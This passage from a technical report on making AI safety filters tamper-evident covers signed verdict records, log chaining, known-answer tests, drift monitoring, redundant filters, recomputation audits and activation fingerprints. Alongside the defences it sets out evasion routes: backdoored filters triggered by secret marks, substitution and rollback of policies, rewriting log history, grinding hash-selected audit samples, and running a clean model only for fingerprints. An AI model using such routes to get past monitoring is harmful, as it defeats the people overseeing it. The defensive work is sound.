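Operators can also choose to ignore verdicts. Agentgateway describes its audit mode as recording the verdict and forwarding the content unchanged. Google's minimum screening starts in an inspect-only mode, and an administrator has to turn blocking on. These modes are useful for trying out a new filter on live traffic. But if an operator forgets to turn blocking on, or an insider turns it off, the system logs correct verdicts without blocking anything.

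### Streamed answers

A chatbot usually displays its answer while the model is still writing it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for scanning this text with a guardrail. In synchronous mode, the default, Amazon Bedrock holds back each chunk of text until the guardrail has scanned it. In asynchronous mode, Bedrock sends each chunk immediately and scans it in the background. Once the guardrail finds a problem, Bedrock blocks later chunks, but the user may already have read the harmful one. A program selects asynchronous mode with one parameter in its request, so anyone who can edit the program can let users see text before the guardrail has scanned it.

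If the filter checks every s characters, the model writes r characters a second and each check takes d seconds, the user can see up to about s + r·d characters of harmful text before the stream stops. Suppose the model writes 300 characters a second and each check takes 0.4 seconds, close to what Jin and colleagues measured for Llama Guard 3 on an ordinary server. With a check every 50 characters, which AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives as the default for Bedrock agents, the user could see about 170 characters. Microsoft's asynchronous filter signals problems in steps of up to about 1,000 characters, so the user could see about 1,120 characters, or nearly 200 words, which is much longer than a password or a short malicious program.

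When Microsoft introduced this mode in November 2023, it warned that users might receive some harmful text and restricted the mode to approved customers (Microsoft, 2023). It has since opened the mode to all customers.

Synchronous mode prevents this leak but can't recall text it has already released. If an answer becomes recognisably harmful only in its tenth chunk, the user has already read the first nine. Holding back the whole answer until the filter has checked it solves this completely, but it adds a delay. At 300 characters a second, the user would wait five seconds, plus the time for the check, for the first word of a 1,500-character answer.

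### A signed record for every verdict

A service can rule out most of these failures by releasing content only in exchange for a signed record of the verdict on it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The enforcement point stores the content x that it is about to release. It draws a fresh nonce n, a random number that it never uses twice, and sends x and n to the filter.
2. The filter judges x and writes the record m = (H(x), f, p, n, t, v). H(x) is the hash of the content, f identifies the filter, p is the version of the policy, t is the time and v is the verdict.
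3. The filter signs the record with its private key and returns it.
4. The enforcement point checks every field. If all the checks pass, it releases the copy of x that it stored in step 1. It must not fetch the content again from elsewhere, because someone could have changed it in the meantime.

| Field | What the enforcement point checks | Attack that the check stops |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | It is valid under the filter's public key | Forging a record, or changing "unsafe" to "safe" on the way back |
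| Content hash H(x) | It equals the hash of the stored copy | Substitution: showing the filter one text and releasing another |
| Filter identity f | It is on the list of approved filters | Sending the message to a weaker filter |
| Policy version p | It is the current version | Rollback to an old, more permissive policy |
| Nonce n | It is the one sent with this message | Replay of an earlier record |
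| Time t | It is at most five seconds old | Holding back a verdict and using it later |
| Verdict v | It is "safe" | Releasing content that the filter rejected |

The identity f can be the hash of the manifest that the evaluator signed after testing. The policy version needs its own field because operators change the policy more often than the weights, and each version number should only ever refer to one text. Bedrock requests also include a guardrail version, but AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration* allows "DRAFT" in place of a number, and people can presumably keep editing a draft after it has been tested.

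The content hash already prevents anyone from using an old record to release a different text. The nonce limits each record to one release, so the number of releases can later be checked against the number of verdicts.

Jin and colleagues tested a similar scheme with signatures made by a trusted execution environment. In 100 trials, they altered the answer after it was signed, and the hash check detected the change every time. It also detected all 10 trials in which they changed the filter's code, because the program's fingerprint no longer matched. These results are expected mathematically, so they mainly confirm that the implementation works.

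The content hash has to cover everything that affects the verdict, so if the filter judges an answer together with the question, x must include both. A matching hash proves only that the filter program received the text. If the program hashes a long message but passes only the first part to the guard model, every check still succeeds. The program should therefore refuse text that exceeds the guard model's limit, or judge it in overlapping pieces and sign "safe" only if every piece passes.

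For streamed answers, the filter can sign a new record for each chunk that includes a hash of the whole answer so far. A 1,500-character answer checked every 50 characters needs 30 records. Signing them takes very little computing time, but running a guard model 30 times may take much more.

### One message through the checks

Suppose a user of the invented service asks which vaccines to get before a trip to Kenya. The enforcement point stores the question, generates the nonce 4d81 and sends both to the filter. (Real nonces and hashes are much longer.) The filter returns a signed record with content hash 9b3e, filter identity 51c7, policy version 12, nonce 4d81, time 14:03:07 and the verdict "safe".

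The enforcement point confirms the signature, then hashes its stored copy and also gets 9b3e. Filter 51c7 is on its list, 12 is the current policy, the nonce is the one it sent, and its clock reads 14:03:08, so the enforcement point passes the question to the main model.

The next message asks for help with a cyberattack. This time an insider controls the connection to the filter and sends the vaccine question instead of the real message, along with the new nonce. The filter correctly signs "safe" for what it received. The signature, filter identity, policy version, nonce and time are correct, but the record contains the hash 9b3e and the stored message hashes to e07a, so the enforcement point withholds the message and raises an alarm.

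The insider could change the hash in the record to e07a, but then the signature would be invalid. They could also send the real message to a forgotten server that still runs policy 11, which had no category for cyberattacks. That server's record would have the right hash and a valid signature, but the enforcement point would reject it because policy 11 is out of date.

### The signing key and the enforcement point

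Anyone who can use the filter's private key can sign any verdict they like. If the key is stored in an ordinary file, an administrator can copy it, and so can malicious code in a library, such as that in the altered LiteLLM packages. A hardware security module, a device that signs on request without revealing its key, prevents copying, but someone who controls the filter program can still use it to sign false verdicts.

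This also limits what the filter identity can prove, because a replacement filter with access to the same key could write the tested filter's identity into its records. To prevent this, something other than the filter has to control which program may use the key. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) does this with special hardware in a test environment where regulators can check the behaviour of AI agents. When the system starts, it creates a signing key inside a trusted execution environment. The hardware attests to that key once, so later signatures don't each need a slow hardware operation.

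The filter could instead tag each verdict with a message authentication code, which is computed with a secret key that the filter and the enforcement point share. This takes less computation than a signature, but the enforcement point could then forge verdicts, and an outside auditor couldn't tell which of the two had made a record. With signatures, the enforcement point needs only the public key, so an attacker who breaks into it finds nothing that would help forge records.

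The enforcement point should run separately from the filter because the filter is more exposed to attack. The filter reads text written by attackers and depends on large machine-learning libraries, and a flaw in any of them could let an attacker take over its process. If the code that releases messages runs in the same process, the attacker controls that too. The enforcement point only has to compute a hash, check a signature and compare a few values, without interpreting any text. A program of a few hundred lines can do this, which is small enough to meet Anderson's standard for a reference monitor.

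The enforcement point also has to be the only path between the user and the model. On the input side, the model server should accept connections only from the enforcement point. On the output side, only the enforcement point should have a connection to the user. Agents make this harder because their tools have connections of their own. Duddu and colleagues built a monitor that checks every tool call but can't observe what a tool does while it runs, so they also use the operating system to restrict which files and network functions the tools can reach. They leave proving that these restrictions were in place to future work.

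### What failing closed costs

An enforcement point that fails closed withholds content whenever it has no valid record, including when the filter is down. Suppose the example service's filter answers in time for 99.9% of its 1,000,000 daily messages. Failing closed then withholds 1,000 messages a day, about 999 of them harmless, since only one message in a thousand is harmful. Failing open would release all 1,000, so about 51 harmful messages would get through that day instead of 50.

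The calculation that favors failing open assumes that failures affect messages at random. But 0.1% of a day is 86 seconds, and an attacker who notices an outage, or causes one by overloading the filter, can send all their messages in that time. Failing closed removes that opportunity, but it lets anyone who can overload the filter stop the service, though the operator will at least notice.

The service loses more messages as the number of components that must work increases. If the input filter and the output filter each answer in time 99.9% of the time, and fail independently, both work for 0.999² ≈ 99.8% of messages, so a service handling a million messages a day loses about 2,000 of them. If each filter had a second copy that failed independently, both copies would fail together for only one message in a million (0.001²), or about once a day for each filter. But real copies share software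 updates and signing certificates, and an expired certificate can disable both, so the operator shouldn't count on the full improvement.

The operator can also approve a smaller filter as a stand-in and add its identity to the list. This keeps the service running with weaker protection, and the records show which messages the smaller filter checked. An emergency switch that turns filtering off is worse, because anyone with access to it can bypass the filter.

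### Counting releases against verdicts

Someone may still find a route that bypasses the enforcement point. To detect this, the operator compares the filter's log of verdicts with the model server's log, which counts the messages the server processed.

Suppose 10 of the day's 1,000,000 messages reach the model by a hidden route. The filter receives the other 999,990, blocks 940 and passes 999,050, but the model server processes 999,060. The number of messages passed in the filter's log should equal the number processed in the server's log, so the difference of 10 is not due to chance. The drop in blocked messages, from 950 to 940, would be too small to notice.

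The operator should match every processed message to a record by its nonce and hash, because comparing totals can miss unfiltered messages. An attacker could request 10 verdicts on harmless messages, never send those messages to the model, and send 10 unfiltered ones instead, and the totals would agree. The operator needs an explanation for every processed message that has no verdict. Some "safe" verdicts will have no matching message, for example because a user disconnected, and these do no harm. At 300 bytes a record, a day's log takes 300 MB, which is easy to store and search.

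An attacker might try to delete evidence from the logs. Duddu and colleagues make this detectable by chaining the entries. Entry i gets the value cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ∥ i ∥ mᵢ), where mᵢ is the hash of the entry's contents and ∥ means joining end to end. Removing, changing or reordering an entry changes every later value. The log's owner could still edit the log and recompute the whole chain, so Duddu and colleagues have the hardware sign the last value. A service without such hardware can send the latest value to an outside auditor every minute. An attacker could then rewrite at most about a minute of history, or roughly 700 messages, without being caught.

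The chain protects only what is in the log, and comparing the two logs fails if the attacker controls both. A dishonest operator could write matching false entries or run a second deployment that keeps no logs. An auditor therefore needs a count of model calls from someone else, such as a cloud provider that bills for each call.

None of this helps if the filter itself is compromised and holds the signing key. Suppose the 10 marked messages go through the normal route to a filter with a backdoor. For each one, the filter signs a record with the correct hash, identity, policy version, nonce and time, but the false verdict "safe", and the enforcement point accepts it. The filter passes 999,060 messages, the model server processes the same number, and every message matches a valid record.

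## Testing the filter while it runs

A filter with a backdoor can sign a valid record for every message, so the operator also has to check what the running filter decides. They can send it messages whose correct verdicts they already know, watch its verdicts on real traffic for changes, or run a second filter on the same messages and compare the results.

### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test is a message whose correct verdict the tester knows in advance. The tester sends it to the running filter by the same route as users' messages. The result therefore depends on everything in use at that moment, including the weights in memory, the threshold in the settings panel and the server that handles the request.

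The tester builds a pool of messages that covers every category in the policy, in the languages and lengths that real users write. People confirm which messages are harmful. The tester then runs the pool through a trusted copy of the filter that was evaluated and records each score and verdict. The pool should include harmful messages that the filter barely blocks. A pool of blatant requests would have missed the raised threshold in the earlier example, because it changed the verdict only on the disguised message. The pool also needs harmless messages so that the tester can detect if the filter starts blocking everything.

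Difficult messages matter for another reason when the filter is a reasoning model, which writes hidden notes before it answers. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports that if an operator limits how many tokens such a model may write, it can run out before it gives a score. The filter program then receives an empty reply and may record a default score. With a limit of 46 tokens, OpenAI's o3 gave valid scores for simple harmless prompts half the time, but it needed a limit of 117 to do the same for harmful prompts with an attack attached. With a limit between the two, most harmless tests would succeed while most of the harmful ones failed.

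Each test message should be used only once, because an altered filter can store it and return the right verdict if it appears again. A tester who sends 100 harmful messages a day therefore needs 36,500 different ones a year. A language model can write variations, but if they all follow one template, the filter can learn to recognise it. The pool of test messages should be kept by someone who has no access to the filter.

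The tests also have to look like ordinary traffic. If they all came from one account at the same time of day, an insider could make the filter work correctly for that account and no other. The tester should spread them over many accounts, servers and hours, and keep the only list of which messages were tests. Afterwards, the tester finds each signed record by its hash and subtracts the tests from the day's counts. Output filters are harder to test, because a safety-trained main model rarely writes a harmful answer on request. Somebody has to insert prepared answers between the model and the filter, and that insertion point then needs its own protection.

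Customers can run similar checks from outside. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation in which Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi K2 model, tested companies that run the model for others. Some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference version in how they called tools.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose the example service sends its filter 100 harmful tests a day. An intact filter misses about 5 of them, with a standard deviation of 2.2. A tampered filter that lets through half of what it would have caught misses those 5 and half of the other 95, or about 52 in total. If the alarm sounds at 13 misses in a day, an intact filter will set it off about once in two years, and the tampered one will set it off every day.

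Weaker tampering is harder to detect from the count. A filter that passes one in ten of the things it would have caught misses 14 or 15 tests a day, which sets off the alarm on about seven days in ten. If it passes one in fifty, it misses about 7, which is close to an ordinary day's count.

Comparing each verdict with the recorded one is much more sensitive, because the tester knows which tests the intact filter misses. If tampering changes a fraction d of test verdicts, n tests chosen independently at random all keep their old verdicts with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. The tester then sees at least one changed verdict with probability 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

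| Tampering | d | 10 tests | 100 tests (one day) | 3,000 tests (30 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes half of what the filter would have caught | 0.475 | 99.8% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Passes one in fifty | 0.019 | 17% | 85% | Over 99.9% |
| Passes one in a thousand | 0.00095 | 1% | 9% | 94% |
| Passes only messages with a secret mark | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As a rule of thumb, about 3/d tests give a 95% chance of detection.

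A changed verdict is good evidence of tampering only if the intact filter would have given the same verdict as before. Language models don't always repeat their outputs, because rounding errors depend on the hardware and on how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through the same model produced 80 different outputs, even with random sampling turned off. Rounding errors should change a guard model's verdict only if its score is close to the threshold, so the tester can run each test several times on the trusted copy and discard any test whose verdict varies.

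The tester can also set the alarm threshold from measurements of honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues measure how much honest runs on approved hardware differ from a reference, then flag only runs that fall outside that range. Approving more kinds of hardware widens the range. For one model they tested, a small change in the sampling settings became hard to detect when honest runs could come from either of two types of graphics processor.

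In the table's last row, d is zero, so sending more tests doesn't help. The filter gives every test its recorded verdict while letting ten marked messages through each day. The tests are very unlikely to include the mark by chance, and guessing it is also unlikely to work, since three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form a trillion sequences.

### Watching the verdicts on real traffic

Drift monitoring compares the filter's current behaviour with its past behaviour. It needs no test messages, but the operator doesn't know which verdicts are correct and has to infer tampering from the verdict totals.

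The simplest signal is the number of blocked messages, which drops sharply under broad tampering but hardly at all under targeted tampering. If harmful messages arrive at random, averaging 1,000 a day, the daily blocked count normally varies by about 31. Real traffic varies more, for instance when somebody runs an automated attack for a week.

The operator can also monitor the filter's scores. Leong compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D = max |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|, where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. When a stream of harmless prompts switched abruptly to mostly harmful ones, the 100-score version detected the change after about 40 messages on average. Smaller changes were much harder to detect. In a simulation, the monitor reached an 80% detection rate only when at least 20% of the messages came from the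 new kind of traffic. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4%, but took about 930 messages.

Even 4% is far too coarse for the example service, where only 0.1% of messages are harmful. If the filter passes half the harmful messages it would otherwise have caught, about 475 scores in a million change, which moves D by at most 0.05 percentage points. With a whole day's scores, a standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises an alarm only when D reaches about 0.14 points. Because the overall distribution hardly changes, the operator should instead count the few messages with high scores.

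Score monitors also raise false alarms. When Leong replaced uniform harmless traffic with a mixture that included general chat, creative writing and code, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. In another experiment, the traffic included inputs altered to fool the classifier, and the monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs because most of these inputs scored like ordinary safe messages.

The baseline should come from the original evaluation. If it came from last week's traffic, an insider could raise the threshold a little each week, and the baseline would shift with it, so each comparison would show only a small change.

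Response time can reveal crude tampering. If a guard model normally takes 0.4 seconds, a program that returns "safe" without running it will answer much faster. The time should also grow with the length of the message, so if it levels off beyond some length, the program may be cutting off the text. But an attacker can add a delay, and a model with a backdoor in its weights takes as long as a clean one.

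### The Claude faults of 2025

Ordinary monitoring can fail even without an attacker. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. On 5 August 2025, the company's servers began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to machines configured for much longer conversations. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Meanwhile, other changes had introduced a fault that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and another that sometimes made the software drop the most likely next token.

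Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation and opened an investigation only late in the month. It deployed a fix for the routing error on 4 September. The company had relied on benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. Its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

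The account concerns Anthropic's main models, but a guard model is also a language model and can run on the same kind of servers. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which is close to known-answer testing. If 100 daily tests had reached servers at random, the chance that at least one went to a wrong server would have been 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55% on the first day and over 99% within a week. That test would have revealed the fault only if the wrong server changed its result.

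This calculation also requires the tests to be independent. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests usually went to the same server. A tester who used one account could have kept reaching the same correctly configured server for weeks.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports a similar problem with language models used to judge whether an AI agent's actions were dangerous. In 50 of 112 batches for one model, the provider supplied a different version from the one Yang had requested. In 36 of those 50, the only trace of the change was a field in each reply that named the version. Operators who rent a guard model should log that field with every verdict.

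### A second filter on every message

An operator can check a filter by running a different one on the same messages, without knowing the right answers in advance. The second filter can block what the first one misses, and each disagreement is a possible sign of tampering. The second filter also checks the marked messages, which known-answer tests don't cover, and it should catch most of them if its makers used separate data.

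How much it helps with ordinary mistakes depends on how often both filters fail together. Suppose each misses a share p of harmful messages, and a fraction b of those misses has a common cause that defeats both. The common cause lets through b·p. Each filter also misses (1 − b)·p for reasons of its own, and if these are independent, they coincide with probability ((1 − b)·p)². Both filters therefore fail with probability

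b·p + ((1 − b)·p)².

For p = 0.05 and b = 0.1, this is 0.005 + 0.045² ≈ 0.70%, compared with 0.25% if the filters were fully independent. In the example, 7 harmful messages would get through each day instead of 2 or 3, still far fewer than the 50 that one filter misses. A third filter with the same common causes would reduce this only to about 5, because the term b·p remains however many filters the operator adds.

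The formula covers mistakes by filters that have not been tampered with. If both filters run on one machine, anyone who controls it can change both verdicts, so some designs place a watchdog on separate hardware.

### How often separate filters fail together

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Knight and Leveson gave each program the same million random inputs and compared its answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

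Each of the 27 programs was right on more than 99% of the inputs, and six never failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed. Some programmers, even at different universities, had made the same mistakes in geometry or in handling rounded numbers. For example, more than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

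Knight and Leveson limited the result to this one small problem. They didn't reject using several versions, but warned that it may be less reliable than independence predicts. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when software must almost never fail, because the number of tests becomes impractical. If two filters each missed one harmful message in 10,000, independence would predict one joint miss in 100 million.

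Yang's language-model judges also often missed the same actions. Two of them each missed 10.5% of 560 dangerous actions. If their misses had been independent, about 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. This gives a b of about 0.46 in the formula above. If the example's two filters shared that fraction of their misses, about 24 harmful messages would get through each day, rather than 7.

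Those two judges came from the same company, but pairing a judge with one from another company worked little better. Pairing a judge with a list of fixed rules did work better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, while the rules and one of the judges together missed only 1.3%, about the rate expected if their misses were independent. But the rules missed 53% on a set of actions that mostly concerned cloud systems, which they weren't written for. Yang warns that no attacker was adapting to the filters, and that the data don't prove the rules and judges are independent.

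The evidence for guard models is less direct. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) measured how often their verdicts agree, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Llama Guard and WildGuard scored 0.66, and the pairs that included ShieldGemma scored 0.47 and 0.48. Two guard models can agree because both are right, so b can't be calculated from these figures. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, so the example's 5% looks optimistic. Both would miss about 17% of harmful items if their misses were independent, and as much as 34.5% if ShieldGemma missed everything Llama Guard 3 missed.

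Upgrading both filters to better models may reduce p but increase b. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often choose the same wrong answer, especially if they share a developer or a basic design, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable.

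Deliberate attacks change both numbers. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked a model protected by seven safeguards, including a guard model and two activation probes. The guard model let through 3% of attacks of one kind and 19% of another. Leong altered inputs to make one classifier score them as safe. This worked for 49 inputs, but Llama Guard still flagged 37 of them. When an attacker could inspect two related classifiers and targeted both, however, both scored the input as safe in 11 of 20 cases.

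### What to do when two filters disagree

The operator needs a rule for when the filters disagree about a message. Suppose each filter in the example also wrongly blocks 0.1% of the 999,000 harmless messages a day, and b is 0.1 for these false alarms too.

| Rule | Harmful messages passed | Harmless messages blocked | Marked messages passed if one filter has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one filter | 50 | About 1,000 | 10 of 10 |
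| Block if either verdict is "unsafe" | 7 | About 1,900 | 0 or 1 of 10 |
| Block only if both verdicts are "unsafe" | 93 | About 100 | 10 of 10 |
| Have a person decide disagreements | 7 | About 100 | 0 or 1 of 10 |

Blocking on either verdict gives the best protection without human work, but nearly doubles the false alarms. False alarms can rise quickly as more filters are added. Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards together refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% expected from measuring each one alone. Most of those prompts resembled harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals.

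Blocking only when both filters return "unsafe" wrongly blocks the fewest users, but an attacker then has to compromise only one filter. The rule makes sense when the operator trusts both filters, but is a poor choice when one of them may be compromised.

The last row assumes that the person always decides correctly. They would have to read about 1,880 messages a day, which takes nearly 16 hours at 30 seconds each, and users would have to wait. If nobody reads the messages in time, the service must fall back on one of the automatic rules. Measured performance depends heavily on how "review" answers are counted. In Yang's study, one judge that often answered "review" instead of "block" missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if every "review" counted as a catch, and 9.8% if none did.

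A less disruptive arrangement uses the second filter only to raise alarms. The service follows the first filter's verdict, and staff later examine the messages that only the second filter would have blocked. In the example, there would be about 950 such messages a day: around 900 harmless ones, just over 40 ordinary misses by the first filter, and nine or ten that carry the attacker's mark. Someone who reads a random sample of 100 will probably see only one marked message and notice nothing odd about it. A program that searches all 950 for phrases that are rare in the rest of the traffic is more likely to find the mark.

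## Re-running or proving the filter's computation

Re-running a trusted copy of the same filter gives clearer evidence of tampering than consulting a different filter, because two different filters can disagree about a message even if nobody has tampered with either. If the copy returns a different verdict on the same text, and rounding can't explain it, a fault or an attacker has changed the filter, the text or the record. An auditor who isn't allowed a copy, perhaps because the supplier keeps the weights secret, can ask for a cryptographic proof of the computation instead. Proofs have become much faster, but they still take far more computation than re-running the filter.

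### The recomputation audit

A recomputation audit re-runs a sample of past verdicts on a trusted copy of the filter and compares the results. It builds on the signed records and the chained log described earlier:

1. For every message, the service stores the exact text that the filter judged, next to the signed record and the filter's score.
2. At the end of each hour, the operator sends the auditor the latest value of the log's hash chain, which fixes that hour's entries.
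3. The auditor chooses entries at random and asks for their texts.
4. The auditor confirms that each text matches the hash in its record, runs it through the trusted copy with the same template, policy text and threshold, and compares the score and verdict with those in the log.

If messages average 2,000 characters, storing their texts adds about 2 GB a day, and the operator has to encrypt, guard and eventually delete this collection of users' conversations.

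The auditor must keep the sample secret until the operator has sent the chain value, because an operator who knew the sample could correct only the sampled entries. The operator must not generate the sample either. Some designs derive it from a hash of the log, so that anyone can reproduce the choice. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) shows that, in a related kind of audit, a cheat can prepare false entries, check which ones the hash selects, and keep changing a detail until the selection misses them. In the paper's test on GPT-2, a small language model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

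If ten verdicts were altered and the auditor checked a 1% sample, the sample would miss all ten about 90% of the time, and a cheat who could try a second time would nearly always escape detection. Lim and Yong therefore have the auditor supply a fresh random number after receiving the commitment, or take one from a public source at a time agreed in advance. They also allow only one commitment per session, because a cheat who registered several could later pick one whose sample misses the altered verdicts.

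Suppose the auditor re-runs each message with probability r, and tampering has altered k verdicts. All of them escape the sample with probability (1 − r)ᵏ, so, as with known-answer tests, the chance of re-running at least one is

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

The backdoored filter in the example service alters about 10 of its 1,000,000 verdicts a day. If each re-run takes 0.4 seconds, the audit has these costs and chances of success:

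| Audit rate r | Re-runs a day | Machine time a day | Chance of catching one in a day | In 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 7 minutes | 1% | 26% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 67 minutes | 10% | 95% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 11 hours | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 111 hours (five machines) | 100% | 100% |

Unlike known-answer tests, the audit can detect this tampering, because it samples messages that the attacker actually sent. But it finds an altered verdict only after the service has released the message. If the auditor samples a fraction r of messages, the attacker gets about 1/r altered verdicts on average before the auditor samples one, so at a rate of 1%, about 100 marked messages get through over ten days. Even auditing every message only shortens the delay, unless the service waits for the result before releasing each message.

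An operator with a second filter can detect tampering much more reliably with less computation. Each day, the operator re-runs the roughly 950 messages that only the second filter would have blocked, which takes a trusted copy of the first filter about six minutes. The copy passes the harmless messages and the ordinary misses, just as the running filter did, but it blocks about nine of the marked ones, and those mismatches point directly to tampering. The random sample is still worth keeping because the second filter may also have a weakness.

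An audit that recomputes the filter's verdicts with a trusted copy catches changes made after the evaluator tested the filter, such as a raised threshold, an altered template or a rewritten verdict. It can't detect a backdoor that was already in the weights during those tests, because the copy contains the same backdoor and gives the same verdicts. If the copy runs on the same machine as the filter, an attacker who controls that machine could alter both.

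### Why honest re-runs differ

Computers store the numbers inside a model with limited precision and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A guard model performs billions of such additions for each message.

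The order depends on the hardware, the load on the server, the software, and how many processors share the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, other users' requests can also affect which sub-networks process a token.

Engineers can remove much of this variation. Karvonen and colleagues cite software that adds numbers in the same order however busy the server is, so the same model on the same type of device gives identical results. The auditor can then require the results to match exactly. An operator who controls both the filter and the trusted copy should try this first, because rounding can then no longer explain a mismatch. An auditor who checks filters on several kinds of hardware, or at several suppliers, still needs a way to tell rounding differences from tampering.

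### Comparing tokens and activations

Karvonen and colleagues offer two methods. Token-DiFR (short for "token divergence from reference") uses only the text that the model wrote. A language model gives each possible next token i a score ℓᵢ and then chooses partly at random. In a common version of this step, the software adds a noise value gᵢ to each score, multiplied by a setting T called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total:

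zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ.

The noise comes from a random-number generator, so two computers that start it from the same seed get the same noise. The auditor runs the trusted copy with the service's seed and calls its preferred token t̂. If the service reported the token t*, the divergence is

δ = z(t̂) − z(t*).

When the two tokens match, δ is zero. If the trusted copy's two best totals are 7.31 and 7.29 and the service chose the token with 7.29, δ is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If the service chose a token with a total of 2.10, δ is 5.21, and rounding is a very unlikely cause. The auditor caps extreme values of δ, averages the results over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs.

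The shared seed leaves very little room to cheat. Without it, the auditor can only check whether the text is plausible for the model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that test by adjusting a compressed model's temperature until its text looked as plausible as the original model's. Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, still detected the compressed model.

In experiments with Token-DiFR, over 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. The method could distinguish a model compressed to 4-bit weights from the original within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. AUC measures how well a score separates two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A subtler change, compressing only the model's stored record of earlier tokens to 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

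Activation-DiFR instead compares the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. At each token, the service multiplies a list a of several thousand activations by a random matrix P and sends the auditor the result, a short fingerprint f = P·a of perhaps eight numbers. The auditor computes f̂ the same way from the trusted copy and measures the distance ‖f − f̂‖. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so a large change in the activations usually shows up in the fingerprint. This method detected 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens.

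*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that no fingerprint of this type can show that the model wrote a text, only that the text and a set of activations fit together. A dishonest service can write anything it likes, run the right model over it afterwards and send a perfect fingerprint. Rinberg and colleagues check answers by re-running them on a separate server with its own hardware and software. This takes less computing time than writing the answers did, because a model can read a finished text 3 to 10 times faster than it can write one. The saving is small for a guard model that returns one token, because nearly all of its work is already reading.

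### When the verdict is a single token

A chatbot produces 300 tokens in a paragraph or two, but a guard model that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" has to judge 300 messages to produce as many. Detecting a change in the guard model's weights probably takes even more messages. A chatbot often has several reasonable next words, so small changes in the weights can alter which one it picks. A guard model gives one answer nearly all the probability for most messages, and would still give that answer if its weights were considerably damaged.

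The auditor should therefore compare scores. If calibration shows that honest re-runs never move a score by more than 0.01, a single message scored 0.03 in the log and 0.995 by the trusted copy is enough to start an investigation. An attacker who stayed within that tolerance would gain very little. With a blocking threshold of 0.5, they could get a blocked message allowed only if the intact filter scores it between 0.50 and 0.51.

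Pooling many verdicts helps detect small changes spread across thousands of scores, such as those caused by compressing the model. But an average hides targeted tampering. In a day's sample of 10,000, one score that is wrong by 0.965 moves the average by less than 0.0001, so the auditor also needs to look at the largest differences. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault that affected 1% of tokens. For one model, the simple average missed the fault, but statistics that gave more weight to rare, large differences detected it.

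Activation fingerprints might even reveal a backdoor before the auditor samples a marked message, because altered weights usually change the activations on ordinary messages too. Nobody seems to have tested this on guard models, and an attacker could evade the check by running the clean filter for the fingerprint and the altered one for the verdict. Karvonen and colleagues consider this kind of trick unattractive because it costs as much as honest service. That reasoning applies to a supplier who compresses a model to save money, but not to an attacker who wants to get ten messages through and doesn't mind running a second model.

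### What a proof of the computation guarantees

Re-running a filter requires its weights, the message and, if the answer was sampled, the random seed. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that customers of a service with secret weights never have all three. A proof of inference lets them check the computation anyway. The supplier first publishes a commitment to the weights W, a short fingerprint that ties it to those weights without revealing them. For each message x, it then returns the output y with a proof that y = F(W, x), where F is the model's exact procedure. The proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing else about W.

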